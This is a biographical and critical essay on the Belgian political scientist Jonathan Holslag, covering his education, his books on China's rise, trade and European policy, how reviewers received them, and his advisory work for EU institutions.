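# Jonathan Holslag: Career, Books and Public Role

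## Education, the Brussels China institute and the doctorate, to 2011

Jonathan Holslag (born 1981) is a Belgian political scientist who writes about China, Asian security and competition between great powers. He taught international politics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-language university in Brussels. Since December 2024 he has been mayor of Tienen, a small city in Flanders.

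### From technical school to the VUB

Holslag came to university indirectly. In an interview with the VUB shortly before he became mayor, he recalled that he had ended up in technical education through "the infamous fall-back system", in which Flemish secondary school pupils who struggle in the general track move to the technical one and sometimes from there to the vocational one. He said that school did not take up much of his mind as a teenager. Afterwards he began training as a non-commissioned officer, took a teaching course and taught in secondary schools for a few years.

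He enrolled at the VUB only after that, in a shortened programme in political science and international relations. An undated CV, *Prof Dr Jonathan Holslag*, also lists studies in history and further courses in defence and geopolitics at the Royal Military School, where Belgium trains its officers. The account of his early years is his own, but the university's research portal provides independent evidence of his degrees by listing his master's thesis and doctorate.

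Holslag has credited the small classes of that time with setting him on an academic path. Students could talk with their teachers during and after lectures. These teachers included the political scientists Gustaaf Geeraerts and Patrick Stouthuysen and the historian Machteld De Metsenaere. Geeraerts had the most lasting influence and later supervised both of Holslag's theses. According to his VUB profile, *Gustaaf Geeraerts*, he works on EU-China relations and structural realism, a theory that explains states' behaviour by the distribution of power among them.

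The two men wrote *Macht of mythe?* ("Power or myth?") together in Holslag's final year as a student, and VUB Press published it in 2006. "That's how the ball started rolling," he told the university. According to its subtitle, the book is a look behind the scenes of the Chinese growth miracle. It also deals with military matters, and Holslag later cited nine pages of it for the claim that Japan had quietly signalled that it would support Taiwan in a conflict with the mainland.

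### The Brussels Institute of Contemporary China Studies

Geeraerts also gave Holslag a place to work, the Brussels Institute of Contemporary China Studies (BICCS), a VUB research centre on China and its relations with Europe. Geeraerts told China Daily in April 2011 that he founded it because the European view of China had never matched what he saw there, and he wanted an institute that could provide "more balanced information". BICCS held public events in Brussels for officials and visiting speakers and published a series called Asia Papers. Holslag contributed "Prudence and Commerce", on China's Africa policy, in August 2007.

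The Flemish research register, researchportal.be, lists the Brussels Institute for Contemporary China Studies as running from 12 October 2009 to 29 September 2017, but China Daily put its founding in 2006. The earlier date must be close to the truth, because the institute issued a paper in August 2007. The register's opening date probably marks an administrative step, such as formal recognition as a research group. Its closing date is easier to accept, as Geeraerts's VUB profile now refers to "the late" institute.

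Holslag's own post is less clear. The Globalist's *Jonathan Holslag*, an author page with an article from July 2009, lists him as head of research, as did his American publisher that year. Project Syndicate's *Jonathan Holslag*, which lists his columns from 2009 to 2012, describes him as a research fellow. His CV lists him as head of the institute, but Geeraerts was still its director in April 2011. The CV dates from after Holslag's doctorate that year, so he may have taken over later, or he may have overstated his role. Head of research is the best-supported title for the years up to 2011.

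The two men worked closely in any case. The VUB research portal names them as joint leaders of a project for an international conference, "Towards a global EU-China partnership", which began in May 2009. Holslag had also coordinated the European Commission's EU-China Academic Network in 2007 and 2008.

### Realism and an early statement of the argument

Most of what Holslag wrote in these years starts from realism, the view that states compete for power and security because no authority stands above them. Each state therefore has to watch what its neighbours are capable of, whatever they promise. This leads to the security dilemma, in which one state arms out of fear, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms as well, and both may end up less safe though neither wanted a fight.

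Holslag has said that he adopted realism for practical reasons. "I am not a dogmatic realist," he said in E-International Relations' interview *Jonathan Holslag* (2015). When he began to study Asia and deal with European institutions, he found realism close to what he saw. He accepted that trade, institutions and identities matter, but ranked them second. His usual term is power politics, by which he means states using economic, military and diplomatic strength to pursue their interests. He gives considerable weight to economic strength. In his view, a country that keeps losing on its balance of payments is losing power, even without any military action.

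An early version of the argument appeared in a Dutch military journal. In *Kruitvat Azië* ("Powder keg Asia"), Holslag (2008) disputed the claim that trade had made war between China and its rivals almost impossible. He cited China's ambassador in Washington, who had said that nobody gives up $51 billion of investment and $270 billion of trade. Holslag granted that Beijing had been careful. Its official defence budget had stayed at around two per cent of national output for a decade, a smaller share than India or South Korea spent, and it had settled several border disputes by diplomacy. Real military spending was higher, however, and he estimated it at between $45 billion and $120 billion.

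He drew the opposite conclusion from the ambassador's point, arguing that a country that depends on trade has more to protect. By his figures, 86 per cent of China's oil imports passed through the Strait of Malacca, between Malaysia and Indonesia, and the frigates and destroyers China had put into service since 2003 could stay on the high seas for long periods. He held that every economic great power at this stage of industrialisation had turned to aggressive mercantilism, meaning state policy that promotes exports and home industry to gain wealth and power over others. He added that armed force had played a central part each time.

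That is a very broad historical claim, and the article supports it with only one detailed case, the American debate of the 1890s over whether to build up naval strength in the Caribbean and East Asia. Holslag's forecast was more cautious. He wrote that China was still far from gunboat diplomacy and that a new Cold War was not imminent. For the time being, the armed forces of Japan and India also limited what China could do.

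### "China and India" and "Ricardo's reality"

Holslag's master's thesis, "China and India. The emergence of trading states and the prospects for peace", dated 14 May 2007, applied this way of thinking to two countries. It clearly gave rise to his first book in English, *China and India* (Holslag, 2009), which took its subtitle from the end of the thesis's title and opened with a chapter called "Emerging Trading States". Columbia University Press released the electronic edition on 23 December 2009, but library catalogues list the copyright year, 2010, so both years circulate.

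At the time, many commentators spoke of "Chindia", expecting the two economies to complement each other, with China supplying the factories and India the software and services. The idea rests on comparative advantage, the principle associated with the economist David Ricardo that two countries gain from trade if each specialises in what it makes relatively cheaply. In a chapter entitled "Ricardo's Reality", Holslag argued that this specialisation would not last. India could not employ its enormous population with software alone, so it would have to build up manufacturing. China was moving into technology and services but would keep its factories, because it needed the jobs to remain stable. He therefore expected the two countries to compete for the same markets and raw materials, and to compete harder the more their reforms succeeded.

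Holslag found support for his argument in the trade figures. *Clash of the Titans?*, a review essay by the analyst David Karl (2012), summarises the case. Trade between China and India had grown fast but was still modest compared with their trade with the rest of the world. It was also lopsided, since India mostly sold raw materials and China mostly sold finished goods. The rest of the book covers the rivalry in public opinion, military planning and regional diplomacy, and describes hostile perceptions on both sides and military tit-for-tat.

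Holslag told TIME that war between China and India was not inevitable, "but peace cannot be taken for granted". He said a clash could begin as a proxy war rather than open war. Both countries were building up interests in unstable countries on their borders, such as Nepal and Burma, and might back opposite sides if politics there collapsed. Each would see any influence the other gained in such a country as a loss.

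### What reviewers made of it

Sumit Ganguly, a specialist on Indian security, called the book's main thesis sound in *Holslag, China and India* (Ganguly, 2010). He credited Holslag with seeing that economic interdependence favoured China and would not dissolve the border dispute. But he thought the parallel between the two countries' development was false, because no Indian government had done anything comparable to Mao's Great Leap Forward, which contributed to at least twenty million deaths. He also thought the claim that India's 1974 nuclear test had been a fizzle was untenable, and he disputed a hint in the book that India had moved troops away from the Himalayas to fight Maoist rebels, a task the army had insisted it did not want.

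Ganguly also made a criticism that has held up over time, that Holslag sometimes dismissed legitimate Indian fears. He wrote that Holslag scolded the Indian press, for example, for reporting Chinese incursions across the poorly marked border, and that he appeared to endorse Beijing's position that these were not incursions.

Karl compared the book with two other accounts. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel was much calmer. He judged that Beijing saw the United States as its main competitor, planned its forces around Taiwan and had a generally positive view of India's rise. He expected the interests that China and India shared as developing states to dampen their rivalry for as long as those interests lasted. Holslag's argument implies that they would not last, because as the economies converged, China would "gradually come to take India more seriously as a challenger". Mohan Malik,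 who wrote a competing book, was as pessimistic as Holslag but saw the danger in territory, above all along the Tibetan border.

### China and India since the book

Holslag returned to the question in a later chapter, "Can India Balance China in Asia?", for Toje's collection *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful?*. By 2015, though, he had lost faith in a premise of his 2009 argument in "Ricardo's reality", that India was turning into a manufacturing power. India "remains an economic joke", he told E-International Relations, and he saw not the slightest sign of durable growth and industrialisation there. If India failed to industrialise, the collision he had described would come later or be weaker.

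Violence still broke out on the border in June 2020, when Chinese and Indian soldiers fought hand to hand in the Galwan Valley, in the disputed part of Ladakh. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first combat deaths on that frontier in 45 years. India responded by banning TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps, but it kept buying Chinese goods, and its trade deficit with China reached about $99 billion in the year to March 2025. Relations later improved somewhat. The two governments agreed on patrol arrangements in October 2024, Prime Minister Narendra Modi travelled to China in August 2025 for the first time in seven years, and direct flights resumed that October. The border was still unsettled going into 2026.

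Holslag's broad point was right. Trade grew many times over without securing peace, and it stayed lopsided, as he had also predicted. But he had expected conflict to start in Nepal or Burma, and it started on the Himalayan frontier, which Malik had stressed and which Ganguly thought Holslag took too lightly. The original part of his thesis was that economic competition would cause conflict, but the clash does not show this, because an old territorial dispute is enough to explain it.

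### "Trapped Giant" and the roads to influence

Holslag's next book, *Trapped Giant: China's Military Rise* (Holslag, 2010), widened his focus from India to the whole of China's neighbourhood. It appeared in the Adelphi series of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute on military affairs. Routledge published it with a 2010 copyright, but some later lists date it to 2011 and include the word "troubled" in the subtitle.

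The book begins with how to measure military power, then covers China's past use of force, its dealings with the United States and the response of other Asian states. Holslag was concerned about uncertainty over China's intentions. China had promised to rise peacefully, but this had done little to convince its neighbours that it would never use force over territory or attempt sea denial, which means keeping other navies out of an area of water without necessarily controlling it. States unsure of Beijing's intentions may arm as a precaution, which could lead to an unpredictable arms race. In the short term, he saw governments cooperating with China in the hope of drawing it into a responsible role, while hedging against failure. This is again the security dilemma, now between China and many neighbours, and it helps explain the title, because the states around China have more reason to resist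 it as it grows stronger.

In "China's Roads to Influence", a 2010 article in *Asian Survey*, Holslag examined the cross-border roads, railways and pipelines that Beijing was promoting as a common good for the region. These networks offered China a gentler way to gain influence. He thought China was promoting them because it feared losing influence to other powers and wanted an open economic order that would serve its interests. Neighbouring countries could use the networks too, but in his view the strongest player was best placed to profit from them.

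Three years later China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of overseas infrastructure and trade links, often called the New Silk Road. Holslag's 2010 article described projects already under way, and its contribution was an early, sceptical account of their purpose. He kept this view and later stated it more sharply. The summary of a newspaper article by Holslag (2016), *Why tensions are inevitable on China's New Silk Road*, describes the project as "a thinly veiled aggressive export policy" that would rule out mutually beneficial partnerships. The 2010 article had left more room for others to gain, even if China gained most.

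### The doctorate

Holslag took his doctorate at the VUB in 2011, four years after his master's thesis and with both English books already in print. He wrote the dissertation, *China's Regional Dilemma: An Inquiry into the Limits of China's Economic and Military Power*, in English, again under Geeraerts. It covered the region rather than only China and India, the subject of his master's thesis, and joined the economic and military sides of his work.

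The method and precise conclusion of the doctoral thesis are harder to establish than those of the books, because the university's record has no abstract. Its title suggests a subject close to that of *Trapped Giant* and the 2008 article, where Holslag asked how far China could turn its growth into power over neighbours who were free to resist.

Holslag took a similar view in *Het verdwijnen van China's vreedzame wereld* ("The disappearance of China's peaceful world"), an essay from about the same time. In it he considered Beijing's claim that China was an exception in the long history of wars for supremacy, a rising power whose strength would benefit all humanity. He called the claim bold and noted that China was far from the first great power to promise a peaceful rise.

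## Professor and author, 2012 to 2024

After his doctorate, Holslag stayed at the VUB as a postdoctoral fellow of the Research Foundation Flanders, which funds basic research at Flemish universities. His project, "The meaning of China's peaceful development", ran from 1 October 2011 to 30 September 2017, according to researchportal.be.

It is less clear when he became a professor. In June 2015 E-International Relations described him as a postdoctoral fellow who taught international politics at the VUB, while *China’s Coming War with Asia*, a podcast note from the US Council on Foreign Relations on his 2015 book, calls him a professor. Both may be right. The Flemish register gives no ranks, but it lists him as a member of the political science department from February 2012 to October 2022, partly alongside the fellowship. That would fit a part-time teaching post, and people in such posts in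 Flanders often use the title. Further memberships began in April 2019 and October 2020, so he probably obtained a fuller position around then.

He taught international politics and diplomatic history. VUB also lists him as responsible for a joint doctorate with the Royal Military School, which began in March 2023, and for a project called "Balancing power and ideals: Leadership for a humane society", which ran from October 2020 to June 2024. He put much of his effort into books for a broad readership. In *Restless mind in a restless world*, a profile on his website, Holslag writes that he prefers not to build them around "a single grand idea", though his 2015 book on Asia does have one.

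### Economic renewal in Europe

In 2014 Holslag published *De kracht van het paradijs* ("The power of paradise"), a 608-page book on how Europe could survive in an Asian century. Hendrik Vos and Kaat Teerlinck summarised it in *Het overleven van Europa volgens Jonathan Holslag* (Ons Erfdeel, 2014). Holslag began with Europe itself, where the euro crisis seemed more or less under control but politicians were trimming budgets instead of reforming, and the welfare state was slowly eroding. He then described a hostile world of trade wars and arms races, with North Africa unstable and Europe caught between China and the United States. He proposed a federal Europe with its own army, a nuclear deterrent and an efficient intelligence service, ready to use its market of 500 million consumers as a source of power.

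The economic part of this programme recurs in his later work. Holslag wanted Europe to respond to competition from emerging economies by raising its standards rather than lowering them, so that its companies would compete on quality, creativity and sustainability. He told E-International Relations that cheap imports increased purchasing power in the short term but eroded industry, and that if China later let its currency rise, Europeans would have to pay more for things they no longer made. He also thought that growth based on cheap goods produced few jobs and a lot of hidden harm, such as pollution and stress.

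Higher standards help European producers only if shoppers will pay for them or governments keep out goods that fall short. Keeping those goods out is a form of trade protection, even when the motive is environmental.

Bio Based Press noted that the book was selling well in the Netherlands. The journalist Fokke Obbema called its vision "daring and inspiring" in *de Volkskrant*, according to *Read a review of Holslag's book 'De kracht van het paradijs'!*, a notice from the organisers of a lecture Holslag gave. Vos and Teerlinck also enjoyed the book, but they objected to its choice between drastic change and collapse. They thought European integration had always advanced through messy compromises between competing interests, which made it slow and inelegant but tougher than people assumed.

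By 2015 Holslag sounded calmer, telling E-International Relations that the decline of the West was "a gradual, creeping process" and that people should not exaggerate it. The Union has since come through Brexit, a pandemic and a major war on its border without the major step towards federalism he thought necessary, which supports his reviewers. He was more accurate about defence. European governments raised military spending sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though they still have no common army.

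### The forecast of war in Asia

In *China's coming war with Asia*, Holslag (2015) returned to the question of his fellowship and argued that China's rise would not be peaceful. The last chapter, "Another great power tragedy", echoes the American scholar John Mearsheimer, the best-known advocate of offensive realism, the theory that states seek as much power as they can get.

Holslag ascribed four "great aspirations" to China's leaders. They want firm control of frontier lands such as Tibet and Xinjiang, acceptance of the Communist Party as the country's legitimate ruler, and respect for China's sovereignty abroad. They also want to recover what they regard as lost territory, including Taiwan, the Japanese-controlled Senkaku (Diaoyu) islands, most of the South China Sea and parts of the Indian border.

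Holslag did not consider these aims a plot, and he thought some of them hard to fault, but he argued that together they would leave the rest of Asia at China's mercy if China achieved them. The Party hoped to secure its position by lifting average income above about $12,000, but an economy of that size would give Beijing enormous resources for coercion. Control of the frontier lands meant control of most of the continent's great rivers, and China's territorial claims conflicted directly with those of other states.

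Holslag remained worried about China despite its record of restraint. He told E-International Relations that Beijing had become flexible in its diplomacy while its core interests stayed the same, and that its neighbours had done most of the accommodating. He expected the security dilemma to take hold in the region too. He thought that as the neighbours armed and looked for allies, an incident in a crowded sea could escalate, and that economic trouble and nationalism would make compromise harder.

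Critics attacked both the reasoning and the evidence. USC US-China Institute's *Holslag, China's Coming War with Asia, 2015* points to the paradox that Holslag refused to treat decades of Chinese compromise as a guide to the future, yet expected the four aims to last because they had lasted so far. His distinction between flexible methods and fixed interests only partly answers this, because peace and trade may also have become core interests.

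The same reviewer complained that Holslag gave no source for many claims about Chinese thinking, and pointed out an error about Japan. Holslag had written that Japan took part in the Gulf War and that most Japanese were willing to scrap the pacifist article of their constitution, but Japan sent no troops to fight, largely because of public opposition and constitutional limits. SHINE's *‘China’s Coming War with Asia’* reported that a Chinese speaker named Qu, apparently the ambassador Qu Xing, called Holslag's points misguided and misleading during a debate in Brussels.

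According to a CV from about 2017, hosted by the Belarusian State University, the publishing house of China's Central Party School bought translation rights to Holslag's work in 2016. The wording suggests that the deal concerned *China's Coming War with Asia*. The school trains senior Communist Party officials, and according to the CV the text was to become part of their education programme. Holslag supplied the CV himself, and there is no independent confirmation of the sale or of any use in teaching.

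By late 2026 the war had not broken out, but tension had grown much as he described. Chinese and Philippine vessels collided repeatedly in the South China Sea, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb in a clash at Second Thomas Shoal in June 2024. China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 and several more in the following years. China's income per head passed $12,000, and Beijing gave up none of its claims.

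He was less successful in predicting how the neighbours would behave. Holslag thought geography, history and economic interests divided them, especially Japan, Vietnam and India, too deeply for much security cooperation. The USC reviewer replied that such cooperation was already under way, and it has since gone further. Japan decided in 2022 to raise defence spending to 2 per cent of national output, and in 2024 it signed an agreement with the Philippines that lets each country's forces train on the other's soil. This may help explain why the clashes have stayed small.

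The forecast is also hard to refute. Holslag gave no date, and he sketched two likely futures that both ended in war, one in which China muddled ahead with slower growth and one in which it got stuck. If war does not come, one can always say that it has not happened yet. The book is more useful as an account of why the disputes are so hard to settle.

### Three thousand years of war

Holslag's next book, *A Political History of the World*, takes the same pessimistic view of a much longer period, from the Iron Age to the present. It appeared in 2018, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. In the conclusion, Holslag (2020) estimates that China spent at least eleven of its thirty centuries at war and that the Roman Empire was in conflict for at least half its lifetime. He writes that if there is a first law of nature in politics, it is the maximisation of power at the lowest possible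 cost.

He reaches this conclusion by examining the usual hopes for peace. Diplomats mostly served the interests of their rulers, and peace conferences grew larger without producing lasting peace. Trade made some states rich enough to frighten others, as the growth of Athens frightened Sparta, and it gave states routes to fight over. He describes a cycle in which a rising power first protects its young industries, then forces its way into foreign markets, and promotes free trade only once it is strong enough to win.

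Holslag is just as sceptical of the remedy that many realists favour, a balance of power in which threatened states band together. Weaker states often preferred to work with the rising power for short-term gain, which made it stronger. His modest practical advice is that diplomats should try to understand how the other side sees its own history and never take calm for granted.

The reviews that Holslag quotes on his website are favourable, though several call the book pessimistic. A stronger objection is that the book is organised around wars, which makes treaties look like failures because the years in which they worked leave fewer events to record. Holslag anticipates this and answers that golden ages were rarely peaceful for everyone, since empires kept order at the centre by exploiting people at the edges. That is a fair point about empires, but it does not show that diplomacy had no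 effect.

Some of his examples weaken his argument, because settlements that eventually broke down could still spare a generation from war. In the conclusion on his website, he says that the Peace of Lodi of 1454 lasted four years, but historians usually credit it with about forty years of relative stability in Italy. He also counts the Congress of Vienna among the failures, although no war broke out between the great European powers for nearly four decades after 1815.

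### Mercantilism and the New Silk Road

In *The Silk Road Trap* (2019), Holslag returned to the subject of trade. He had used the word mercantilism since his earliest articles, and in the Dutch edition, *De Nieuwe Zijderoute*, he explains where it comes from. An adviser to Louis XIV held that the world had only so many ships and so much gold, so one country's gain had to be another's loss. A state therefore had to avoid trade deficits at all costs, because they drained money away. Holslag says he does not share this zero-sum view, but he does think that China's government treats trade as a means to power and that Europe has failed to notice.

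In *Silk Road Trap* (2019), Holslag describes China's economic system as a circuit. The state channels household savings into industry, which then produces more than the country can absorb. Companies export the surplus and earn foreign currency. State banks lend part of that money abroad, and the borrowers spend it on Chinese railways, ports and equipment, which keeps the factories busy. By his account, China issued more of these export credits and cheap loans than all other major economies combined. He therefore thought the Belt and Road Initiative would worsen Europe's position. It helped Chinese companies win markets in other countries where European firms had been selling.

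He reviewed more than a hundred Chinese policy documents and company statements, and followed the strategy through eleven sectors. This partly answers the complaint about sources in his 2015 book. He found that the EU had made no real progress on its seven main policy goals with China and had lost ground on at least two. His headline figure was a loss of €1.4 trillion to China since 2006 on the current account, which covers trade in goods and services and income from investments.

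The Dutch edition adds local cases. Belgian exports to China did not grow between 2014 and 2018, although the Chinese market expanded by over 6 per cent a year. Freight trains on the new rail links arrived in Europe full and went back half empty. At the Liège hub of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, 95 per cent of parcels were coming into Belgium.

The imbalance has grown since then. The EU's deficit in goods with China was around €165 billion in 2019. In 2024 the EU imported about €519 billion of goods from China and exported about €213 billion, a deficit of just over €300 billion, and in 2025 the deficit exceeded €350 billion. These figures exclude services, where Europe has a surplus, so they are not directly comparable with his, but the trend is clear. He had predicted that China would not rebalance its economy any time soon.

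In *A Global Rorschach Test* (2019), Giulio Pugliese, a lecturer at King's College London, agreed that China took advantage of open markets without opening its own, but he thought that Holslag exaggerated the danger and shared the "faulty economic logic" of Donald Trump's trade advisers. He pointed out that consumption had become the main source of China's growth and that the country had even run a current-account deficit in early 2018, and he expected its ageing population to import more. So far, events have supported Holslag on this point, as China's overall surplus in goods passed $1 trillion in 2025.

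Pugliese's more basic objection, that a deficit does not automatically mean a loss, still stands. Holslag wrote that China had reduced growth in most European countries. In national accounts, output equals consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports. A trade deficit is negative in this formula because imports are subtracted to keep foreign production out of the total. A Chinese phone that costs €300 adds that amount to both consumption and imports, and the two cancel out. The formula cannot show that Europeans would have produced more without the phone, and they did receive goods for their €1.4 trillion.

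Majalla's *The Silk Road Trap* makes a related criticism, that Holslag never explains why a deficit with one country should matter to a region that runs a surplus with the world. He does address this, arguing that many member states also have an overall deficit and that the eurozone does not share the gains of surplus countries such as Germany well enough to compensate. The deficit could therefore strain the Union politically even if the totals balance. This argument and his warning about losing industries that are hard to rebuild are both better than the one about growth.

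Majalla's reviewer also found no specific policies in the conclusion apart from stronger but fewer standards. That is a little harsh, because Holslag also wanted a binding timetable for reducing the deficit and equal treatment in return for market access, though he left the details open. Earthbound Report's *Book review* (2019) praised his use of Chinese sources, but the reviewer thought his call for Europe to "reclaim leadership" sounded like privilege, and asked why China should accept institutions that the West had dominated and refused to reform.

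European policy has moved somewhat closer to his position. Pugliese already listed tighter controls on foreign investment in 2019, and in October 2024 the EU imposed extra duties on Chinese electric cars to offset state subsidies. Little evidence shows that Holslag's book caused these changes, as many others were making similar arguments.

### From China's strategy to the West's mistakes

His academic papers took the same direction. He published on China's export policy in 2016, and researchportal.be lists "Chinese Mercantilism: the case of the EU-China relations" (2020) under Astrid Pepermans and Holslag. The entry gives no journal or page numbers. The work is probably Pepermans's doctoral thesis, supervised by Holslag, which would show that a student took up the idea but would be weak evidence for his own views.

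In May 2021 Holslag published "Self-Betrayal: How the West Failed to Respond to China's Rise" in *The International Spectator*, a few months before his book *World Politics since 1989*. In the article, he asked why the West had allowed China's rise. The question is awkward for a realist because realism suggests that strong states will try to hold back a rising rival, yet Western governments had helped to make China rich.

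Holslag explained why in an interview that September with Laczo (2021), *The West's Strategic Mistakes and Broken Resolve*. He said Western governments had followed a policy of "constructive engagement", expecting trade and dialogue to slowly make countries such as China and Russia more open. In practice they pursued business but neglected the politics. Large companies, which came to see their future in emerging markets, lobbied for caution, and consumers got used to cheap Chinese goods and Russian gas. Holslag, who had taken part in some of the EU's internal evaluations, said officials knew the policy was failing but lacked the courage to change it.

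In *World politics since 1989*, Holslag argues that thirty years of liberal pretence "made dictatorship strong", and he traces this decade by decade. In the 1990s the West talked about liberal values but seldom attached conditions to trade. After 2000 it fought reckless wars in Iraq and Afghanistan while its dependence on authoritarian states grew. In the 2010s those states began to push back. Meanwhile, countries such as Turkey learned to deal with both China and the West without committing to either, a strategy he calls "hard hedging".

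Wiley-VCH's *World Politics since 1989* reproduces only favourable review extracts, so the weak points have to come from the argument itself. Holslag told Laczo that China and Russia had made clear from the start that they were unlikely to change. If so, tougher conditions might have failed as well. He answers that the greater damage was at home, where democracies lost industry and the will to defend their values. That argument is stronger. Russia invaded Ukraine less than six months after he spoke to Laczo, and the energy crisis that followed showed how costly dependence could be.

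His account of the developing world was weaker. Laczo summarised the book as saying that poverty had greatly increased in South Asia, Africa and Latin America, and Holslag did not correct him. By the World Bank's measure, the number of people in extreme poverty has fallen by hundreds of millions in South Asia since 1990, though it has risen in sub-Saharan Africa. Holslag also underestimated India, as he had before, saying that it still exported mostly raw materials and only a modest amount of IT services. But manufactured goods make up most of India's goods exports, and its services exports were already worth over $200 billion a year.

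"Controlling the Mine? Assessing China's Emergence as a Minerals Super Power", published in the *Journal of Contemporary China* in November 2021, examined how much control China had gained over materials that other countries needed. In 2008 Holslag had stressed China's own reliance on imported oil. China's control over materials became an urgent subject when Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium in 2023 and of several rare earths in 2025.

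VUB's portal shows 11 citations for this article and one for "Self-Betrayal". These counts would probably not bother Holslag, who told E-International Relations that being quoted by a few dozen doctoral students was not real impact.

The portal lists no new book after *World Politics since 1989*. Its paperback followed in July 2023, and Abbey's describes it as continuing the story to the invasion of Ukraine. The latest publication on the portal is a March 2023 article in the newspaper *De Tijd*, in which Holslag and four co-authors argued that the Belgian army needed a territorial reserve.

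## Adviser, lecturer and columnist

Holslag began his advisory work in 2007 with the EU-China Academic Network, which the Visegrad Summer School describes as an academic forum organised by the European Commission. The Globalist still listed him as one of the network's experts in July 2009, after his time as coordinator.

More assignments followed. His CV of about 2017 lists these:

| Period | Institution | Subject |
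|---|---|---|
| 2007–08 | European Parliament | China's relations with the developing world |
| 2008–09 | European Commission | Evaluation of the EU's Asia strategy |
| 2010–11 | European Commission | Strategic dialogue with China and India |
| 2011 | European Commission | China's trade policy |
| 2011–12 | European Parliament | China's economic transition |
| 2011–13 | European Commission | Security outlook in Asia |
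| 2012 | European Parliament | China's military transition; maritime security in Asia |
| 2013 | European Parliament | Relations between Europe and Southeast Asia |

Holslag compiled the list himself, and an entry could refer to anything from a long study to a short briefing. His work on China in Africa is the best documented publicly.

### China in Africa, 2007 to 2012

The European Parliament's Development Committee commissioned *China's Resources and Energy Policy in Sub-Saharan Africa*, a 62-page study by Holslag, Geeraerts, Jan Gorus and Stefaan Smis (2007). This is probably the "multidisciplinary" research that Holslag led for Parliament, as described in *Prof Dr Jonathan Holslag*. Members of Parliament had been holding hearings on the subject since 2006, when the killings in Darfur and a huge China-Africa summit in Beijing drew attention to it.

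The committee adopted its own report in February 2008. According to the European Parliament's *Chinese policy and its effects on Africa* (2008), members welcomed China's practical help to African countries but regretted its cooperation with repressive regimes. They wanted cooperation to carry political conditions and proposed a permanent consultative body for the EU, the African Union and China. They also wanted to keep the EU's arms embargo on China as long as Chinese weapons fuelled conflicts in Africa and elsewhere.

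The full Parliament approved the report that April by 618 votes to 16, with 17 abstentions, according to the parliamentary tracking website Parltrack. Agence Europe (2008) reported that the main message of Ana Gomes, the Portuguese member who drafted the report, was that cooperating with China was preferable to treating it as a competitor. It is unclear how much the committee took from the VUB study.

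A month before that vote, Holslag defended the European position in Berlin. In *EU is not scrambling with China over Africa*, a Ghana News Agency report, Glover-Mani (2008) called him a professor and an EU policy adviser on China. Holslag was not yet a professor, and "EU policy adviser" probably overstated his part-time work for the EU institutions. He denied that Europe saw China as a threat to its interests in Africa. He said the worry was that African leaders might not spend their new income on development, and that China glossed over human rights.

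Four years later, Holslag gave a less flattering account of Europe's motives at a Washington hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He recalled that France and Italy had warned of danger to European economic interests. Bartholomew (2012) said in her *Opening Statement of Commissioner Carolyn Bartholomew* that the hearing would examine the economic, security and foreign policy sides of Europe's relationship with China. The programme for the commission's *China-Europe Relationship and Transatlantic Implications* (2012) lists Holslag on the foreign policy panel with the German China specialist Gudrun Wacker.

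In his written testimony, *The Limitations of EU-China Cooperation in Africa*, Holslag (2012) reviewed twelve things Europe had wanted from China in Africa, ranging from openness about mining revenue to joint peacekeeping. China had discussed all twelve with Europe and had changed its behaviour on three: conflict diamonds, illegal timber and the illegal arms trade. He found partial cooperation on timber and arms, and none on the other ten. At least seven EU member states held their own talks with Beijing about Africa, but none had gained anything practical from them.

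Holslag blamed both sides. Chinese officials generally believed that growth would bring stability by itself, so they saw little reason to attach political conditions to their projects. Many also regarded European talk of democracy as a pretext for interference. But they had practical reasons to doubt the EU too, because the Commission was good at writing proposals but bad at getting member states to carry them out. When China evacuated its citizens from Libya in 2011, it asked France and NATO for briefings and Greece for logistical help, and did not use the EU's own structures.

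Holslag advised the Americans against forming a quiet alliance with Europe to contain China in Africa. "Balancing is thus neither desirable nor feasible," he wrote. He thought Europe should first try to compete. China was lending African governments money for infrastructure and taking payment in raw materials, and he saw no ethical or economic reason why Europe could not do the same. This put him at odds with Parliament, which had said in 2008 that Europe must not copy China's methods. He also wanted Europe and the United States to help African regional organisations set standards for all outside partners, including India, Brazil and the Gulf states. He argued that Washington should encourage the EU to do more for African security before asking it to play a role in the Pacific.

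The EU later accepted part of the economic argument. In December 2021 it launched Global Gateway, a plan to mobilise up to €300 billion for infrastructure and other investment abroad, about half of it meant for Africa. The plan does not copy China's loans for raw materials, and nothing links it to his testimony.

Holslag's security advice has a worse record. The EU opened a military training mission in Mali in 2013 and closed it in 2024, after the country's military rulers had turned to Russia. A larger European presence did not bring the influence he expected. China, meanwhile, expanded its own role, sending an infantry battalion to the UN mission in South Sudan in 2015 and opening a naval base in Djibouti in 2017.

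### Special adviser to Frans Timmermans

In 2015 Holslag became special adviser to Frans Timmermans, the Dutch politician who was then first vice-president of the European Commission. Special advisers are outside experts who help a commissioner while keeping their normal work. They serve around 25 days a year on average, with or without pay (European Commission, 2026). Paid advisers normally receive, for each day, one twenty-second of the basic salary of an official in one of three middle or senior grades.

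However, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, the Commission's special advisers could speak directly to commissioners and might see confidential papers, though they had no power to take decisions. She put their number at about 50 at any one time. In 2016 she opened an inquiry into the Commission's checks for conflicts of interest. She inspected the appointment files for 2015 and 2016, found that the checks had improved and suggested ten ways to tighten them. The inquiry did not deal with individual cases.

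Holslag's contribution is unclear because the CV gives only the appointment. Timmermans was mainly responsible for better regulation, the rule of law and relations between the EU institutions, while other commissioners handled trade and foreign policy. Holslag may still have advised him on China, since a vice-president takes part in the Commission's wider decisions.

It is also unclear exactly when and why the appointment ended. *Europe in US-China Rivalry*, an interview in The Diplomat (Kuo, 2020), still introduced Holslag as special adviser in January 2020, but he reportedly resigned later that year. Timmermans had taken charge of the EU's climate programme in December 2019, and advisers' contracts normally ran for a year, so the job may have become less relevant to Holslag's expertise. His public criticism of the Commission's China policy is another possible reason, but he was making that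 criticism while he still held the post.

### Armed forces and policy networks

Holslag kept up his early links with the armed forces. His CV lists guest lectures at the Belgian and Dutch defence colleges and at the NATO Defense College in Rome, which trains senior officers and officials. HCSS describes him as a reserve officer in the Belgian forces. He also sat on the scientific board of the Royal Military Academy, and in 2015 he joined a group of "wise men" advising the Belgian defence minister.

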